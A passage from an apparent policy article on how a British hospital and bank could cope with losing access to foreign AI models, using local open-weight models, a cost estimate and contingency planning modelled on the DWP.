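None of the five would restore the hospital's service in January. The Council's trials might help soonest, because they could begin with existing supercomputers and models. If Cosine delivers Lumen Sovereign in the first quarter of 2027, it could be one of the first British models in the trials. The Council's other aim, trusted access to foreign models, would not help here, since Britain asked for an exemption in June and did not get one.

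The bank and the hospital can protect themselves without any of these proposals. Each could install an open-weight model on machines it controls and test it on old cases before an interruption. The running costs are small. If the hospital processed 2,000 letters a day, with 2,500 tokens to read and 500 to write for each, it would use five million input tokens and one million output tokens, which would cost about $11 at the undiscounted price of Mistral Large 4.

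The larger costs are the machine and the staff, who have to keep the software secure and check that the model does not mark an urgent letter as routine. The bank probably has engineers who can do this, but many hospitals don't, so they would benefit most from a shared backup that the health service ran.

Staff also need to know what to do when their usual model becomes unavailable. The Department for Work and Pensions had rehearsed its response to an attack. In November it took its online services down as a precaution. Regular payments continued, but claimants could not update their details or make new claims online. A hospital could prepare in the same way by deciding now, before the government chooses between the five proposals, which letters the backup model should process first and which could wait for a doctor.
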